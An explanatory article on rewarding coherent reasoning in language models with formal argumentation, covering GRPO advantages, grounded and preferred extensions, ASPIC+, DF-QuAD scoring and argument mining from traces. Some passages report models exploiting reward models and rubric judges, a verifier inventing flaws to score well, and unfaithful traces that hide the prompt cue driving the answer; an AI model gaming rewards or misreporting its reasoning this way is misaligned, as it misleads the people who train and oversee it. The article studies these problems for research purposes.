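# Rewarding coherent reasoning in language models with formal argumentation checks

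## What a coherence reward would measure, and why anyone wants one

A coherence reward is a score that a language model earns in training when the claims in its written reasoning fit together and support its answer. Most training for reasoning instead rewards a correct final answer. Formal argumentation, a field of logic and artificial intelligence, studies which claims are acceptable given the objections among them, and offers a way to compute a coherence score. A program or a second model turns the reasoning into a graph of claims that support and attack one another, a fixed procedure determines which claims are acceptable, and the score depends on the result. Whether the score is useful depends on what answer-only rewards miss and how coherence is defined.

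### Reasoning traces and checkable answers

Current language models usually write at some length before answering a hard question. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers judge this writing, divides the exchange into a query (the question and any accompanying documents), a reasoning trace (also called a "chain of thought") made of intermediate steps, and an answer. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Some evaluators split the trace at every sentence, some split it at blank lines, and some have another model split it.

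Models learn to write useful traces largely through reinforcement learning, in which they try a task, receive a score and adjust. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an introductory book on this kind of training, explains that it is used because for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right steps, but a program can check the result. For example, the program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run tests on a code patch. However, a naive comparison will reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

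DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, R1-Zero, which was prompted to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for proper use of the tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

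The training rule was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ responses (16 for R1-Zero), the checker gives response $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the rule converts each reward into an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose two responses out of eight are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token (word or word fragment) in a response receives the same advantage, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. A lucky guess in the middle of a correct response is therefore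 reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. A coherence term would have the most influence in these groups, because only it would give the responses different rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If all eight responses are correct, but four have a total reward of 1.00 each and four have 1.01, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages would be −0.005 and +0.005. If every answer is wrong, the most coherent one would get the highest advantage.

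### What a reward for the answer leaves out

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning". A model can reach the right number through flawed logic or through errors that happen to cancel. This was common in 2024 models. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the ProcessBench benchmark, on which the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning traces reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems. Newer models may well do better, but an outcome reward doesn't require their reasoning to be valid.

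Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied how traces change during outcome-only training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle-like tasks and took two measurements. For causal importance, they cut the trace short at successive points and forced the model to answer. If its final answer is already just as likely after a few words, the rest of the trace didn't contribute to it. For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and asked a second model to recover it, once with the question in view and once without. Matching guesses count as a sign that the trace is self-contained. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On the tasks where both ended up low, a model that answered without a trace learned about as well. These tasks probably didn't need written reasoning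 at this model's scale, so rewarding correct answers didn't push the model to improve it. When Yu and colleagues added either measurement to the reward, both tended to rise and accuracy held steady, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to reward the trace as well as the answer.

The other complaint in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is that many problems, such as proofs, have no final answer to check. This is much more common outside mathematics, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) puts "the vast majority of real-world tasks" in this class. For these tasks, developers often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies to each response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies open-ended questions in fields such as medicine and science. Even when a stronger model applied the rubric during training, judges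 with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the model as it was before training. Guo and colleagues had already avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them in large-scale training.

Argumentation looks attractive here because a coherence score needs no answer key, and an ordinary program can compute it once the argument graph exists. The graph is the weak point, since a neural network will usually have to build it.

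Developers can also reward the steps directly, which is known as a process reward. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two kinds on grade-school word problems, using a model with half a billion parameters. Their process reward was the fraction of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. They also tried mixtures:

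$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

Process reward alone gave 63.73% accuracy, against 53.75% for outcome reward alone. But on a 45-question sample, only 22% of the process-trained model's traces were well formed and free of contradictions, against 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the model before training. A judge model also flagged frequent contradictions in its long traces. These measurements conflict with the abstract's claim that the process-trained model writes better steps. The mixture with $\lambda = 0.9$ produced 60% well-formed, contradiction-free traces, with 61.10% accuracy. Each result comes from a single run and the sample is tiny, so the exact figures are not reliable. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a reward that scores each step separately doesn't penalize contradictions between steps. Unlike a coherence reward, process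 reward also needs a worked solution for every question.

The main alternative to a coherence reward is a trained verifier. Shao and colleagues trained one to read whole proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1, then used that score as the reward. The first version of the verifier could earn full marks by predicting the right score while inventing flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the alleged flaws existed. The resulting system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In mathematics, a coherence reward would have to improve on a method that already works. The case for it is stronger where arguments are informal and experts can't easily supply training scores.

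### Four things people call coherence

Coherence can mean *no unresolved conflict*. A trace about whether a museum should move a painting out of its north room fails this standard if it states that the room is damp and, ten lines later, that the room is dry, without ever settling which. A trace that raises an objection and then answers it meets the standard. During training, R1-Zero began to stop, write "wait" and re-examine its earlier steps, and a measure that penalised every conflict would penalise this too.

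It is easy to avoid conflict by claiming very little. In "The room faces north. The frame is gilt. Move the painting," no statement conflicts with another, but the first two give no reason to move the painting. A stricter kind of coherence requires the conclusion to be supported by accepted claims, meaning claims that survive the objections against them.

A trace can also contain a good argument for moving the painting but end with "leave it", so that *the answer doesn't match the conclusion*. *VeriLogic* (2026), a method for training models on logical reasoning, includes a reward term for this kind of agreement. It compares the reasoning along each path with the outcome of a submitted proof and with the final decision. If a path correctly judges a statement true but its proof fails, it earns 1 for the judgement and 0 for both proof and consistency. These checks cover explicit verdicts and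 proof outcomes but do not cover most individual sentences.

Another sense is *smooth flow*, which means that sentences come in a sensible order, with connecting words and no abrupt jumps. Language models produce this easily, and of the four senses it has the least to do with argumentation. Lee and Hockenmaier use "coherence" for something between support and flow. For them, a step is incoherent if it relies on something the trace hasn't introduced, for example if it adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step produced a 42. They concede that such judgements are subjective. Current evaluations tend to score coherence alongside other qualities. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for instance, has a judge model rate faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality, each from 1 to 5.

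An argument graph can represent conflict and support, and also the match between conclusion and answer if the final answer is a node in the graph. From here on, "coherence" means these three together and excludes flow.

### What a coherent trace can still get wrong

Coherence is compatible with a false answer. An invented example:

> The embassy is in the capital. The capital of Australia is Sydney. So the embassy is in Sydney.

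The claims fit together and support the answer, but the answer is wrong because Australia's capital is Canberra. Unless someone adds that fact to the graph, no claim attacks the mistake and the trace scores well. An incoherent trace can also reach the right answer. For example, it may give a train's arrival time as 10:20 in one line and 10:30 in another without explaining the change, then correctly answer 10:30.

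*Validity*, in the logician's sense, belongs to an inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Much good reasoning falls short of it:

> The clinic normally opens on weekdays. Today is Tuesday. Nothing suggests a holiday. So the clinic is open.

This reasoning is coherent and sensible but not valid, because the premises could all be true on a day when a burst pipe has closed the building. Conversely, in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so an inference can be valid even when the trace containing it is incoherent. Some authors use "valid" more broadly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, a definition that includes much of coherence.

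The gap that matters most for safety is between coherence and *faithfulness*, meaning how far the trace reports what actually produced the answer. (Some papers use "faithful" for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is a different property.) Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which metal suits a power cable, and a stray line in the prompt lists the answer as B:

> The cable must carry current with little loss. Copper conducts better than iron. Option B is copper, so the answer is B.

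The trace is coherent and its answer is correct. But if we change the stray line to C, which is iron, and the model switches to C and writes an equally tidy paragraph about strength, then the stray line was producing the answer and neither trace mentioned it. A coherence score depends only on the text, so it would be high both times. Detecting the problem takes an intervention. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes.

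### Where argumentation can enter

The most direct use is to extract a graph of arguments from the model's trace, score it for coherence, and add the score to the model's reward. Developers can also leave the trace alone and train the model on argumentation problems, such as working out which arguments in a given graph can be accepted. An engine can compute the right answers, so this is ordinary training with checkable rewards, and developers hope the skill carries over to other reasoning. A more cautious use is to keep coherence out of training, because a model rewarded for coherent text may learn only to look coherent. Developers instead apply the check to finished traces and discard bad ones or flag them for a person.

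Researchers used argumentation in reward design well before this, but for other purposes. Gao and Toni (2014), in *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, used it to reconcile conflicting expert advice. They tested it in a simulated football game where learning players, the takers, try to win the ball from hand-programmed keepers. Each piece of advice was an argument, such as "tackle the ball if you are the taker closest to it" or "mark a keeper if you are the closest taker to that keeper". Two arguments attacked each other if they gave one player two jobs or two players the same job. A ranking of aims, with winning the ball from its holder at the top, cancelled attacks from lower-ranked arguments on higher-ranked ones. The program then computed the grounded extension, the set of arguments that survives under the most cautious rule of acceptance.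 Gao and Toni proved that this set never contains recommendations of two actions for one player or the same action for two players.

A player that followed its recommendation earned a bonus in addition to the game's own reward. On average over 30 experiments, takers trained with the bonus won the ball sooner than takers trained by the standard method, in both two-taker and three-taker games. They also beat a fixed strategy built on the same advice, which suggests that learning could correct some of the experts' mistakes.

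In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) tried to reduce the human labour needed to train a reward model. In their experiment, an agent moved through a maze, and the reward model had to learn from people which paths were better. They treated each path as an argument that attacked any path differing from it by more than a set distance at some moment. They then used sets of mutually compatible paths to extend a few human judgements to many similar cases, turning 100 comparisons into 4,115. The reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons rose from 79.8% to 84.7%. Starting from 200 comparisons, the method barely changed that accuracy, though the agent still performed better. When they alternated between collecting judgements and retraining, extending the judgements made the agent perform worse.

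Neither project scored a model's own reasoning, because neither learner produced any. In the football game, human experts supplied the arguments, and the players only chose whether to act on them. In the maze, an "argument" was a route, and it counted as attacking another route if it went somewhere else.

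## Choosing a formalism and computing which claims stand

Before a program can score a trace, its designer has to decide what the argument graph contains and which procedure evaluates it. There are three main candidates. Abstract frameworks contain only arguments and attacks. Structured argumentation also represents the premises and rules inside each argument. Quantitative bipolar frameworks have both attacks and supports, and give each argument a number. The choice matters because they can disagree about the same trace. Suppose someone asks a model how to get to a meeting, and its trace contains four arguments:

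- $a$: Take the 9:40 train, because it arrives in time.
- $b$: Engineering works delay the line.
- $c$: The works ended yesterday.
- $d$: The live board shows no delay.

Here $b$ attacks $a$, $c$ attacks $b$, and $d$ supports $a$.

### Attacks and the grounded extension

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced abstract frameworks. A framework is a pair $(A, R)$, where $A$ is a set of arguments and $R$ lists which argument attacks which. The content of an argument does not affect the evaluation. For the train trace, $A = \{a, b, c, d\}$ and $R = \{(b,a), (c,b)\}$. The framework cannot record support, so $d$ is an unconnected node.

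A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. The set $\{c\}$ defends $a$ because $c$ attacks $b$, $a$'s only attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is *admissible*. The set $\{a, c\}$ is admissible, but $\{a\}$ is not, because it does not attack $b$.

Now let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments that $S$ defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of $F$, meaning the smallest set $S$ for which $F(S) = S$. In a finite graph, a program can find it by starting from the empty set and applying $F$ until nothing changes:

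$$F(\emptyset) = \{c, d\}, \qquad F(\{c,d\}) = \{a, c, d\}, \qquad F(\{a,c,d\}) = \{a, c, d\}$$

The empty set defends exactly the arguments with no attackers, $c$ and $d$. Once $c$ is included, it defends $a$. Nothing defends $b$, because its attacker $c$ has no attackers, so the process stops at $\{a, c, d\}$. Raising the objection about engineering works doesn't count against the trace, because the trace also answers it. A coherence measure needs this behavior to tolerate models that stop and re-examine their earlier steps.

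### Why a reward wants a single answer

Dung's main alternative is the *preferred extension*, an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Dung proved that the two notions coincide whenever a finite graph has no cycle of attacks, so the train trace has just one preferred extension, again $\{a, c, d\}$.

The grounded and preferred extensions can differ when arguments attack each other. Suppose $b$ and $c$ rest on two contradictory notices from the rail operator, with nothing to indicate which is newer. Then $b$ and $c$ attack each other. Only $d$ has no attackers, and it defends no other argument, so the grounded extension shrinks to $\{d\}$. There are now two preferred extensions, $\{a, c, d\}$ and $\{b, d\}$, one for each way of settling the dispute.

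A reward based on preferred extensions would need a rule for handling several of them. *Credulous* acceptance requires an argument to be in at least one extension. That would accept both $a$ and $b$, so the trace could earn full marks whether it recommended the train or warned against it. *Sceptical* acceptance requires an argument to be in all of them, which is safer but can take much more computation. Ten separate disputes like this one would produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ preferred extensions. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019) lists the worst-case complexity of each option. Grounded acceptance takes polynomial time. Under preferred semantics, credulous acceptance is NP-complete and sceptical acceptance is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, which is thought to be harder still.

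Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, so the same graph always gets the same verdict. This is a stronger reason to use it than ease of computation, since most traces probably give graphs small enough for a good solver to handle under other semantics too. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of argumentation problems with an engine to check the answers, uses grounded semantics for eleven of its twelve tasks.

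This caution is sometimes excessive. Suppose the trace replaces $c$ with two claims, that the works ended on Sunday and that they ended on Monday. These attack each other, and each attacks $b$. The grounded extension is again just $\{d\}$ and leaves $a$ undecided, although the works are over either way. Both preferred extensions contain $a$. The trace has an unresolved conflict, so some penalty is fair, but the conflict doesn't affect the answer.

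A bigger problem is that abstract frameworks don't represent support. *Arguing with Doubt* (Müller, 2024) cites an analysis of six collections of debates, in which 62% of the relations between claims were inferences, 23% were rephrasings and only 15% were conflicts. Reasoning traces may have a different mix, and some of those inferences would be inside single arguments, but a graph that records only attacks still leaves out a lot. In the train example, deleting $d$ makes no difference to $a$. Similarly, a trace that recommends moving a painting because the room faces north and the frame is gilt contains no attacks, so the grounded extension includes every claim in it.

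### ASPIC+: looking inside the arguments

Structured argumentation deals with this by building arguments out of smaller parts. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, describe one of the standard systems. Its premises are either axioms, which no argument can attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to attack. Its rules are either strict or defeasible. A strict rule ($\rightarrow$) guarantees its conclusion if its premises hold, while a defeasible rule ($\Rightarrow$) only creates a presumption. An argument is a tree that runs from premises through rules to a conclusion, and each smaller tree inside it is an argument too. (The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from the warrant behind it, is an informal relative.)

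One way to write the train trace uses four ordinary premises and four rules:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1 &: \text{Timetabled} \Rightarrow \text{InTime} \\
r_2 &: \text{Works} \Rightarrow \neg r_1 \\
r_3 &: \text{Ended} \rightarrow \neg \text{Works} \\
r_4 &: \text{BoardClear} \Rightarrow \text{InTime}
\end{aligned}
$$

The arguments $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ use rules $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ respectively. The conclusion $\neg r_1$ means that $r_1$ does not apply today.

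ASPIC+ has three kinds of attack. *Undermining* contradicts an ordinary premise, as $c$ does with its conclusion that there are no works. *Undercutting* denies that a defeasible rule applies in a particular case. Here $b$ undercuts $a$ because the timetable is a poor guide during engineering works, though the train may still be on time. *Rebutting* contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule. If $r_2$ had been $\text{Works} \Rightarrow \neg\text{InTime}$, $b$ would have rebutted $a$.

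The English sentence "works delay the line" fits either version of $r_2$. An undercutting attack goes only one way, but rebuttal between two defeasible conclusions goes both ways, so $a$ would also attack $b$. Suppose the trace never mentions that the works have ended, and all the arguments are equally strong. In the rebutting version, whether the train arrives in time stays undecided. In the undercutting version, the timetable argument fails, but the conclusion survives through $d$ because the live board is a reason that doesn't depend on the timetable. Dung's graph would reject $a$ outright.

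Preferences settle some of these conflicts. An undermining or rebutting attack succeeds, or becomes a *defeat*, unless the attacker is weaker than the part it attacks. An undercutting attack always succeeds. To decide which argument is weaker, the designer ranks the individual premises and defeasible rules, then applies a principle for comparing whole arguments. The *last-link* principle compares only the last defeasible rules used in each argument, or the premises if there are no such rules. The *weakest-link* principle compares all the ordinary premises and defeasible rules, so one weak early step can weaken the whole argument. The program then computes the grounded extension from the defeats.

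Modgil and Prakken illustrate the difference between last-link and weakest-link with a professor who snores in a library. The example has three rules: snoring is misbehavior, people who misbehave may lose access, and professors keep their access. The first rule is the weakest and the second is the strongest. Last-link compares the final rule in each argument, so the professor loses access. Weakest-link compares the weakest rule in each argument, so the professor keeps access, because the argument for exclusion depends on the rule about snoring. Many people prefer the last-link result here because the real conflict is between the two rules about access.

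A second example has the same structure but a different subject. Someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky, but this person loves fitness, and fitness lovers presumably don't like whisky. Here weakest-link seems better, because doubt about an early factual step should carry through to the conclusion. Modgil and Prakken suggest last-link for legal and other normative rules and weakest-link for questions of fact. Traces often mix the two, for example by predicting whether a train will be late and recommending whether to take it, so a single setting will probably fit some steps badly. The setting also affects how hard the reasoning is for models. On ArgGYM, Qwen3.5 27B completed 50.1% of tasks under last-link and 28.5% under weakest-link.

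A structured formalism takes this extra work, but it can detect missing support. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) uses this in LARA, a language in which researchers or AI agents write out the case for a scientific claim so that a program can check it. LARA also has undermining, rebutting and undercutting attacks, and its checker computes a grounded extension. A claim is *justified* if at least one complete argument for it is accepted, *defeated* if complete arguments exist but all are rejected, *contested* if none is accepted but some remain undecided, and a *gap* if there is no complete argument. In one example, the claim that a new method improves accuracy is a *gap* while a mandatory question about other data is unanswered. A later version supplies the missing evidence but also cites an experiment in which the improvement vanished, and the claim becomes *defeated*. The painting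 recommendation would also be a *gap* as long as no rule leads from gilt frames to moving paintings.

Rules and attacks are declared explicitly in LARA, but a model writing a trace doesn't declare them, which makes a coherence reward difficult. None of the rules $r_1$ to $r_4$ appears in the train trace, so an extractor would have to supply them. If it labels a shaky generalization as strict, nothing can rebut the conclusion. If it leaves out the strict rule that married people are not bachelors, a trace can call the same man married and a bachelor without creating a conflict. Modgil and Prakken give conditions under which the accepted conclusions are guaranteed to be consistent, but the guarantee covers only rules that someone has written down.

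### DF-QuAD: strengths instead of verdicts

A quantitative bipolar framework adds supports to the graph and gives each argument $x$ a starting score $\tau(x)$ between 0 and 1. A *gradual semantics* then computes a final strength $\sigma(x)$. A common choice is DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"). Rago, Toni and colleagues developed it in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* for problems such as controlling a building's ventilation. DF-QuAD removes the jumps found in the older QuAD method, where adding one very weak supporter to an argument with strong attackers could raise the argument's strength from 0 to a fairly high value.

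The first step combines the strengths $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ of all the attackers of an argument, and separately those of all its supporters:

$$\mathcal{F}(v_1, \ldots, v_k) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - v_i)$$

The result is 0 if there are none. Call the combined attack $v_a$, the combined support $v_s$ and the starting score $v_0$. The final strength is

$$
\sigma(x) =
\begin{cases}
v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \geq v_s \\
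v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a
\end{cases}
$$

An argument's score moves from its starting value part of the way to 0 when the attack is stronger, or part of the way to 1 when the support is stronger.

Let the starting scores be 0.5 for $a$, 0.7 for $b$, 0.8 for $c$ and 0.6 for $d$. Nothing attacks or supports $c$ and $d$, so they keep their scores. The attack from $c$ reduces $b$ to $0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.14$. For $a$, the support of 0.6 exceeds the attack of 0.14, so its strength is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.14) = 0.73$. Leaving out some of the arguments gives different results:

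| Arguments in the trace | Does the grounded extension contain $a$? | DF-QuAD strength of $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | yes | 0.50 |
| $a, b$ | no | 0.15 |
| $a, b, c$ | yes | 0.43 |
| $a, b, d$ | no | 0.45 |
| $a, b, c, d$ | yes | 0.73 |

Without $d$, the grounded extension still accepts $a$, but its DF-QuAD strength is only 0.43. Many systems use 0.5 as the pass mark, and the two methods would then give opposite verdicts. They also rank traces differently. DF-QuAD scores the trace that ignores the objection but cites the live board (0.45) slightly above the one that answers the objection (0.43). This happens because $c$ removes $b$ completely in Dung's framework but only weakens it in DF-QuAD, where what remains of $b$ still counts against $a$. A model that raises an objection and answers it well therefore scores lower than one that never mentions it (0.43 against 0.50), which is an unfortunate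 incentive for a reward meant to encourage careful reasoning.

The numbers also depend on where the starting scores come from. One option is the confidence of the model that wrote the arguments. *MArgE* (2025), which checks claims by merging arguments from several language models, instead has a separate language model score each argument, and in one configuration fixes the main claim at 0.5. Either way, the reward again depends on a neural network, and a formal calculation doesn't make that network's scores more reliable. If the scorer had given $d$ 0.1 instead of 0.6, $a$ would have ended at 0.48. A designer can avoid the scorer by starting every argument at 0.5, but then a careful measurement gets the same starting score as a wild guess. In this example, $a$ would have a strength of 0.625 with $d$ and 0.375 without it.

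There is also no consensus on the right formula. *Quadratic energy*, another popular semantics, subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters to get $z$, then moves the argument's starting score a fraction $z^2/(1+z^2)$ of the distance to 1 if $z$ is positive, or to 0 if it is negative. With the same starting scores, it puts $a$ at 0.51 instead of 0.73, so a strength of 0.73 does not mean a 73% probability. Researchers are still proposing new semantics, such as the one in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026).

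Cycles also make strengths harder to compute. In an acyclic graph, a program can start with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and work forwards, computing each strength once. In a cyclic graph, it has to keep updating the strengths, and *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) points out that they may never settle. For example, under DF-QuAD, two arguments that attack each other and both start at 1 will switch together between 1 and 0 forever. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, extended the method to cyclic graphs with all starting scores at 0.5. They sketched a proof that a solution always exists but only conjectured that it is unique. This is a real drawback for a coherence measure, which has to handle mutual contradictions.

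Gradual strengths have an advantage in GRPO training because they usually differ between responses, even when a yes-or-no verdict would be the same for the whole group. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation, unless the designer drops it, will also magnify differences that are only noise in the starting scores.

No formalism has yet performed best overall in experiments. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compares several ways of using argumentation to help language models make decisions. On six sets of debates, the paper's own method, based on DF-QuAD, reached 78.4% accuracy, against 74.4% for asking the model directly and about 65% for ArgLLM, an earlier DF-QuAD method. Part of the new method's gain came from using a model's direct estimate of the answer as the main claim's starting score, since accuracy fell with a starting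 score of 0.5. But 0.5 is better for measuring coherence, because otherwise the result partly measures whether another model agrees with the answer. On fact-checking, Han and colleagues used grounded semantics to filter retrieved evidence, and this beat direct answering from the evidence in all six settings. These experiments measured decision accuracy, so they are weak evidence about which formalism best measures the coherence of a trace.

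### Turning acceptance into a score

The simplest score is 1 if the grounded extension contains the argument for the conclusion and 0 otherwise. This gives no credit for partial success. If the train trace also contains an unanswered objection that the 9:40 doesn't run on Saturdays, the extension no longer contains $a$ and the score drops to 0, just as it would if neither objection were answered.

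A more lenient score is the fraction of objections to the conclusion that are answered in the trace. An objection counts as answered if some member of the grounded extension attacks it. In the Saturday version, the score is 0.5. The extension contains the conclusion exactly when the score is 1, so this is a graded form of the same test. But it weights all objections equally, and a trace that contains answers to nine minor objections and none to a fatal one would get 0.9.

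If a trace raises no objections, the share is zero divided by zero, and the designer has to pick a value. Choosing 1 gives full marks to a trace that never considers what might go wrong, while choosing 0 pushes models to invent weak objections that they can easily rebut. Using the share of all arguments in the trace that are in the extension would be worse, because the original train trace would score only 3 out of 4, losing a point for mentioning the engineering works.

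The score also has to reflect whether the answer matches the reasoning, since a trace might argue for the 9:40 but end with "take the coach". A workable rule is to find the argument whose conclusion matches the final answer and use the share of objections to that argument as the score. If the trace contains no such argument, the score is 0. The original train trace gets 1, the Saturday version 0.5 and the coach version 0. With gradual strengths, the check compares the strength of the conclusion with the answer. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) do this for forecasts, using thresholds, in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*.

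The reward also needs a rule for undecided conclusions. With the two contradictory notices, the objection is neither defeated nor established. LARA's separate statuses would let a designer score "contested" above "defeated". It would also make sense to give full marks to a trace that concludes that the notices conflict and the question is open, because rewarding only accepted recommendations would push the model to pick a side.

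### False premises that nothing attacks

Suppose the works did not end yesterday, and the model made up $c$. Nothing in the trace attacks $c$, so the grounded extension still contains both $c$ and $a$, and the score is still 1. ASPIC+ gives the same result. It would allow an attack on $c$ if $c$ is an ordinary premise, but not if the extractor had labelled it an axiom. DF-QuAD leaves $c$ at 0.8 because an argument without attackers or supporters keeps its starting score. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) calls this principle *stability*, and the standard gradual semantics all satisfy it.

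Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, object to this on philosophical grounds. In their example, someone argues that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. A listener may doubt that Alex said it, or suspect that Alex knows nothing about violins, without having a counterargument. Most standard semantics would force the listener to accept the argument anyway. Müller and colleagues define alternatives that let the listener reasonably reject it unless something supports the doubtful premise. These are closer to how people argue, but they permit several positions on the same debate, while the grounded extension conveniently gives only one. They also don't determine which premises deserve doubt.

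Something outside the trace has to supply that information. A scorer informed that the works are still going on could start $c$ at 0.1, which would lower $a$ from 0.73 to about 0.49. Or a fact-checking program could add an argument that attacks $c$, which would remove $a$ from the grounded extension. Both fixes make the score more useful, but it then depends on the facts as well as the trace's coherence, and its reliability is limited by the information available to the scorer or fact-checker.

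## Turning a reasoning trace into an argument graph

The examples so far began with a finished list of arguments, but a model writes prose, and something has to find the arguments in it. Researchers call this task *argument mining*. They developed it mainly on essays, debates and scientific abstracts, which differ from reasoning traces in several ways. Here is the train trace as a model might actually write it:

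> The 9:40 gets in at 10:25. Ten minutes to walk, so 10:35, and the meeting is at 10:45. But there are engineering works on the line. Maybe the coach? It leaves at 9:15, too early. Wait, the works ended yesterday. And the live board shows no delay. So the 9:40 gets there in time. Take the 9:40.

The extractor has to find the argument for the train ($a$), the objection about the works ($b$), the reply to it ($c$), the live board ($d$) and the links between them. It also has to decide how to treat the arithmetic and the coach.

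### Splitting the text and labelling the parts

Treating each sentence as one unit is a reasonable start, but some sentences contain more than one step. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because it contains a result and a plan. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that takes less work, which cuts a trace at words that often open a new step. This works only if models use such words when they change direction. According to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can write more compactly and don't always use them.

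The usual measure of accuracy is F1, which is 100 if the extractor finds every unit and adds no false ones. Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026), in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, trained a language model on about 2,850 annotated texts and reached 85.4 on persuasive essays by students. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, prompted general-purpose models such as GPT-5. Their system scored 75.7 on 42 short arguments from a textbook, and some of the mismatches were harmless, such as keeping together two sentences that the textbook's author had separated. It scored only 33.0 on the student essays, largely because that test required boundaries identical to those in the human annotation. Loose boundaries are acceptable for a coherence score, as long as every claim appears in the graph once.

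The next step is to label the units. Essay annotators typically distinguish main claims, claims and premises, and Rocha and colleagues' system scored 86.4 on these labels. Traces need more labels because much of the text, such as the plan "Maybe the coach?", doesn't claim anything. Lee and colleagues use eight labels, including planning, reasoning, assumption, restatement and reflection (comments such as "Looks good"). The best model they tried scored 86.5 against human labels. *TRACE* (2026) also classifies the sentences of model traces, using categories from Toulmin's model of argument.

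### Finding the links

Linking the units is harder. One debate in *CU-MAM* (Gemechu and Reed, 2025) has 24 units and therefore 552 possible links, of which only 21 are real. Gemechu and Reed trained a model to judge each pair of units and also to predict which links belong to the same line of argument. With the units supplied, it scored 70.4 at finding links in student essays. The strongest version without this structural training scored 60.9, and GPT-4o, which saw only a few examples, scored 56.4. The weaker versions often linked a premise straight to a distant conclusion, skipping the step in between.

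However, when Gemechu and Reed trained the model on one collection and tested it on others, its link scores fell from 70–81 to 58–66. The scores of a system trained on essays would probably fall at least as much on reasoning traces.

Rocha and colleagues report a link score of 70.9 on the essays, but their system probably started from the correct units, because its score for labelled units is higher than its score for finding them. That would be impossible if it had to find the units first. They also list an earlier system by Morio and colleagues at 67.9 for links, whereas Pirozelli and colleagues list it at 55.7 when it starts from raw text. Pirozelli and colleagues' own system scored 0.4 on links from raw essays and 22.9 when given the correct units. On medical abstracts, which are shorter, it scored 51.5 with the correct units.

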